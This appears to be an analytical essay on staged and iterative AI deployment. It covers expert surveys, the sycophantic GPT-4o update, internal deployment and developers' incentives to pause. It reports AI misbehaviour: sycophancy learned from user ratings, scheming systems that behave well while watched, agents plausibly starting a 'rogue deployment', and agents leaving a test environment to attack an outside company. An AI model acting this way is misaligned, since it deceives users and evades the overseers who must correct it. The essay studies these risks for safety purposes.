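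A developer can partly address the problem of scale by releasing a product first to whole communities instead of scattered individuals. If it opens the product to everyone at two universities, it can see what happens when most of the people around a user have it too. This can reveal harms within a community but not national ones, such as an effect on an election. The developer can keep monitoring and account limits in place after general release to counter misusers who wait until then. The delay may itself be useful if defenders use the time, but the early stage is still a poor predictor of later misuse.

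Experts gave staged deployment moderate support in a 2024 survey. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. The largest group, 29 people, specialised in AI safety. The others worked on critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Only 8% came from industry.

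| Risk | Agreed that staged deployment would reduce it | Rank among 27 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 62% | 22nd |
| Disruption of critical sectors | 59% | 21st |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | 58% | Joint 14th |
| Damage to democratic processes | 51% | Joint 13th |

The experts approved of staged deployment more for weapons than for any other risk, but its rank among the measures was lowest there because they approved of other measures even more. For example, 87% agreed that outside audits before release would reduce weapons risk. The low rank fits the objections above, since a weapon needs only one determined user, who can wait for the wider release.

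Uuk and colleagues also asked each expert for the ten measures that would work best together. Staged deployment appeared in 41% of the lists, compared with 64% for outside audits. If the experts had picked ten of the 27 measures at random, each measure would have appeared about 37% of the time, so 41% is a weak endorsement. Almost none of the experts thought staged deployment was technically infeasible.

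The ratings also generously assume that the law requires each measure, that companies carry it out well, and that competent regulators oversee it. Most staged releases of language models since the survey have met at most the second of these conditions. Because the survey predates the limited releases of 2026, it is evidence of what informed people expected and can't show how those releases turned out.

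### Learning from one model to make the next one safe

OpenAI applies the second premise to whole generations of models. Under what it calls iterative deployment, the company releases each model, learns from how people use it, and applies the lessons to a more powerful successor. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at almost any mental task.) The company wanted society to work out what it wants from AI "while the stakes are relatively low", and described its method as "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration".

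OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, a developer can only practise for the jump by treating today's systems as more dangerous than they appear. The company gives this as its reason for withholding GPT‑2. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* now treats the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If progress is continuous, the company argues, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

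The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which one of its staff wrote in a personal capacity. The reply points out that a predictable trend can still bring drastic change. OpenAI itself expects a bigger difference between today's world and the world after AGI than between the 1500s and today. In an earlier announcement, it had also acknowledged that methods that rely on human supervision would not work on AI systems much smarter than people. If so, lessons from today's models may not apply to those smarter systems, where they matter most.

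The reply also rejects uncertainty as a reason to carry on and learn, arguing that if an experiment is likely to kill everyone, "we aren't obliged by scientific honor to run the experiment anyway".

A capable system's own behaviour could also make the early stages misleading. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for a system that behaves well while it is weak and people can still correct it, then stops once they can't. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) describe "scheming" systems that "covertly and strategically pursue misaligned goals". They worry that a developer could unknowingly use such a system in its own research, where the system could gain access and resources "without being detected, controlled, or overseen".

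This problem is more serious than a rare fault because a longer trial does not help. A trustworthy system would pass every early stage, but so would a scheming one that could tell which stage it was in. A clean record would therefore not change the developer's estimate of the risk.

Defenders of iterative deployment have a reasonable argument that it reduces the risk of deception in the near term. If abilities grow gradually, some model will probably try to deceive people before it is good at it, and its developer will catch it and learn from the attempt. Real use offers many more chances to catch a clumsy attempt than a laboratory does. But this helps only if developers notice the attempts and fix their cause. If they merely train the visible signs away, the next model may deceive people in ways that are harder to detect.

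OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and says it may one day limit a risky model to trusted users or release only the tools the model has developed. The second premise is therefore fairly safe to rely on for ordinary mistakes, weak for misuse, and no help against a system that can recognise when it is being tested.

### Faults show in what the developer measures, soon enough to matter

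OpenAI's update to GPT‑4o in April 2025 is the clearest public case of a stage that measured the wrong thing. The update combined several changes, including better use of people's feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they made the model sycophantic.

In one change, OpenAI added a reward signal to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In this kind of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the model learns to write more answers like those that scored well. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

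OpenAI then judged the new version partly by the same kind of rating. Users in the A/B test liked the model, but they would be expected to like a model that had learned to earn their approval. A measure used to train a system is therefore a poor independent check on it.

The best warning came from expert testers who thought the model felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

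The third premise failed in the small stage and partly held in the large one. Full release revealed within two days a problem that the A/B test had missed. The larger number of users alone doesn't explain this, since more thumbs-up ratings would only have confirmed that people liked the model. After the release, OpenAI also looked at other signals, including what users told it. A small stage might have found the problem with a few hundred people if it had asked them to describe the new version in their own words.

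Other harms develop too slowly for either stage to catch. In its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. At the time, it was releasing a major update to GPT‑4o every two to three months. If one version made some people dependent on it, and this took four months to show, OpenAI would already have replaced that version and would have to guess whether the new one did the same.

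OpenAI promised several changes to how it approves a new version:

- It would treat faults of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy or a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its deployment process, and improve its offline tests and A/B experiments.
- It would sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch.
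- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to drop GPT‑6.1 Astra fits the first promise, because the company stopped a launch over the model's deception and failure to follow instructions. It is only partial evidence that the company has changed, since those faults were much more serious than flattery and appeared in a flagship model that was bound to get close attention. A harder test of the promise would be a minor update that had excellent ratings but made two testers uneasy. The Astra decision also has no bearing on the promises about sycophancy tests and an alpha phase.

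### Harm in the early stages is small and reversible

Restricting a first stage to 1% of users usually cuts the harm from an ordinary fault by about 99%. It helps much less when one user can do great damage, or when the harm remains after the software is withdrawn. For example, a developer cannot recall leaked weights. OpenAI took a day to return everyone to the old GPT‑4o without disrupting the service, but it could not reverse a decision someone had made because the model encouraged an impulse.

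The earliest stage is usually internal deployment, in which a system is available only to the organisation that developed it. Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, expect the most advanced systems to do their first real work at this stage, and some to remain internal for their entire service life. In 2025 they found that governance of internal deployment "appears absent".

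Developers usually measure exposure by the number of users, and internal use involves a few thousand employees instead of hundreds of millions of customers. But an internal system may have fewer safeguards than the public version, wider permissions, and access to the company's own research. An agent that can edit the code used to train its successor could do more lasting harm in one session than a chatbot does in a million. Developers should therefore measure an agent's exposure by what it can access and change as well as by how many people use it.

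A stage gate on public release cannot prevent harm from a model that its developer never intends to release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that they plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running on their own without people knowing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked an outside company in July 2026. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a prototype that the company never intended to release.

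But internal use is also the stage that a developer can watch most closely and stop most easily. No customer has built a product on the system, and no contract obliges the company to keep it running. When the long-task model misbehaved, OpenAI paused access, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, gave users more control, and then restored access to a limited group. The company took this as confirmation that iterative deployment is valuable. The episode does support the first premise, but a company can't count on being able to pause a model that has learned to hide what it is doing.

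The remedy is to require approval before internal use as well. Stix and colleagues looked at how other industries handle dangerous things before sale, including biological agents, new pesticides and experimental aircraft, and found recurring requirements to assess risks, restrict access, and share safety-critical information with selected outsiders. They recommend that AI companies test for scheming before using a system internally, set access levels according to need, and have one body approve internal deployment while another monitors it. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause work if they can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes is a step in this direction, but it applies only once the model is running.

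### The developer will stop when the evidence says so

Developers do sometimes stop even though it costs them money, so the premise that they will is not naive. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT‑4o within days, paused its long-task model, and dropped GPT‑6.1 Astra before launch. In August 2026 it also paused a major training run over cybersecurity risks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that a significant number of jobs stayed paused until the company could move them to more secure environments.

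Outsiders mostly learn about cases where a company stopped, because a pause is hard to hide and can make the company look responsible. If a company saw a worrying result and continued without any disaster, the public would probably never hear of it. The known cases therefore show that developers can stop, but can't be used to estimate how often they stop when they should.

A company also has weaker reasons to stop than the public does. Let q be the probability that a warning is real, H the harm to everyone if it is real and the company carries on, s the share of that harm that falls on the company, and K the cost to the company of pausing. A company that considers only its own interests will pause when

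q × s × H > K, or q > K / (s × H)

Suppose a pause costs 1 unit, the harm would be 50 units, and the company would bear a fifth of that harm through lawsuits and lost customers. The company will pause if the warning has more than a 10% chance of being real. If the cost of the pause is the same for everyone else, the public would want the company to pause at anything above 2%.

Competition widens the gap. If customers would leave for a rival during the pause, the company might lose 4 units by pausing, and it would then wait to pause until the warning was 40% likely to be real. The public's cut-off would hardly move, since most of those customers would still get a useful product from the rival. Stix and colleagues expect the pressure to be strongest in AI research, because a company that automates its research first can pull further ahead, which creates a "winner takes all" race. They also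 expect companies to release less to the public to keep that advantage, which would leave outsiders fewer stages to observe.

Rivalry can also encourage caution, because a company that releases a bad model may lose customers to a safer competitor. This pressure works for faults that customers notice and dislike. It worked less well for flattery, which many customers liked, and it doesn't work for harm to people who aren't customers.

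Early evidence is nearly always ambiguous, so much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, criticised the company's account of iterative deployment because he thought it biased the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The GPT‑4o launch a few weeks later fits that description, since the testers suspected a problem but had no proof.

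In its reply to OpenAI, MIRI argues that a company which thinks its product could cause human extinction bears the whole burden of showing that it won't. OpenAI hopes that more capable AI will help make later AI safe. MIRI objects that nobody knows how capable a system must be to do that work, how capable it must be to cause a catastrophe, or which level AI will reach first. MIRI writes that if OpenAI is wrong about those thresholds, "then their strategy is lethal."

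A strict stage gate is a compromise between these positions. The developer must produce evidence before each expansion, but only about the next stage. That is sensible for a system whose worst likely failure is recoverable. For a system that might cause an irreversible disaster, even a small first stage needs the kind of proof that MIRI asks for, because there may be no chance to apply what a failure teaches.

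*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in 2024, and they generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Noetel (2026) reports that 272 experts assigned the most responsibility for addressing AI's risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to those who govern it, such as regulators and standards bodies.

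Experts are less confident that anyone will force a developer to stop. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, questioned 24 American experts over three rounds in early 2025 about 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. Over the rounds, the experts became more sceptical that most of the measures were feasible. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising, and mandatory audits as among the least promising. Outside audits ranked first in the 2024 survey, but its participants were told to assume a legal requirement and competent enforcement. The two results are compatible if audits would work well but are unlikely to become compulsory.

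If developers will face nothing stronger than voluntary standards for some years, the most useful step is for them to publish, before each stage begins, the result that would make them stop. A public commitment makes it harder for a company to carry on after that result, because everyone can see the company break its commitment.

### When a clean stage makes things worse

A stage that finds nothing can do harm if people read too much into it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a serious fault, and believes that the first stage has a 60% chance of revealing such a fault. If the stage is clean, the developer should lower its estimate to

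(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) = 4.3%

But if the stage really had only a 10% chance of revealing the fault, the correct figure is 9.1%, and the developer would start the next stage believing the risk was less than half its true size.

The early stage of GPT‑4o's rollout, an A/B test, may have made a harmful release more likely. The test had almost no chance of detecting sycophancy, yet OpenAI seems to have given its result more weight than the testers' doubts. Without the test, the company would have had less reason to overrule the testers.

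False assurance can also cancel the benefit across many releases. If stages prevent 41% of the harm from faults that testing misses, as in the example of the four premises, each release does 59% as much harm as it otherwise would. A developer that feels safer and therefore makes 1.7 times as many equally risky releases will cause about the same total harm as before. The same happens if the developer cuts back on testing because it expects the first users to find the faults.

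Planting a known fault is a good way to check any monitor, including an A/B test. OpenAI could deliberately train a version of the model to flatter users and see whether the test's measures detect it. If they don't, a clean result for the real candidate is no evidence about whether it flatters, and OpenAI should base its decision on the testers' unease.
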